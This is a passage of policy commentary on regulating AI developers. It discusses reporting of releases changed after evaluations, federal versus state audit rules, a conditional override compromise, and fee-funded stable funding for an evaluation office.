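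- Developers could have to report which releases they had delayed or changed because of an evaluation. After a few years without any such changes, legislators would have good reason to suspect that the rule was hollow.

Companies would probably resist some of these changes more than others. OpenAI seems to support federal audits partly because they could spare it a different audit in every state, so it might not support a law that let states add their own. A conditional override, in which federal rules replace state rules only while the federal government enforces them, would be a reasonable compromise because companies could still have a single set of rules. Stable funding might be easier to agree on. Developers that have to pay for an evaluation anyway would benefit from an office with enough staff to read the results promptly, and a hostile Congress would find it harder to underfund an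 office that collected its own fees.
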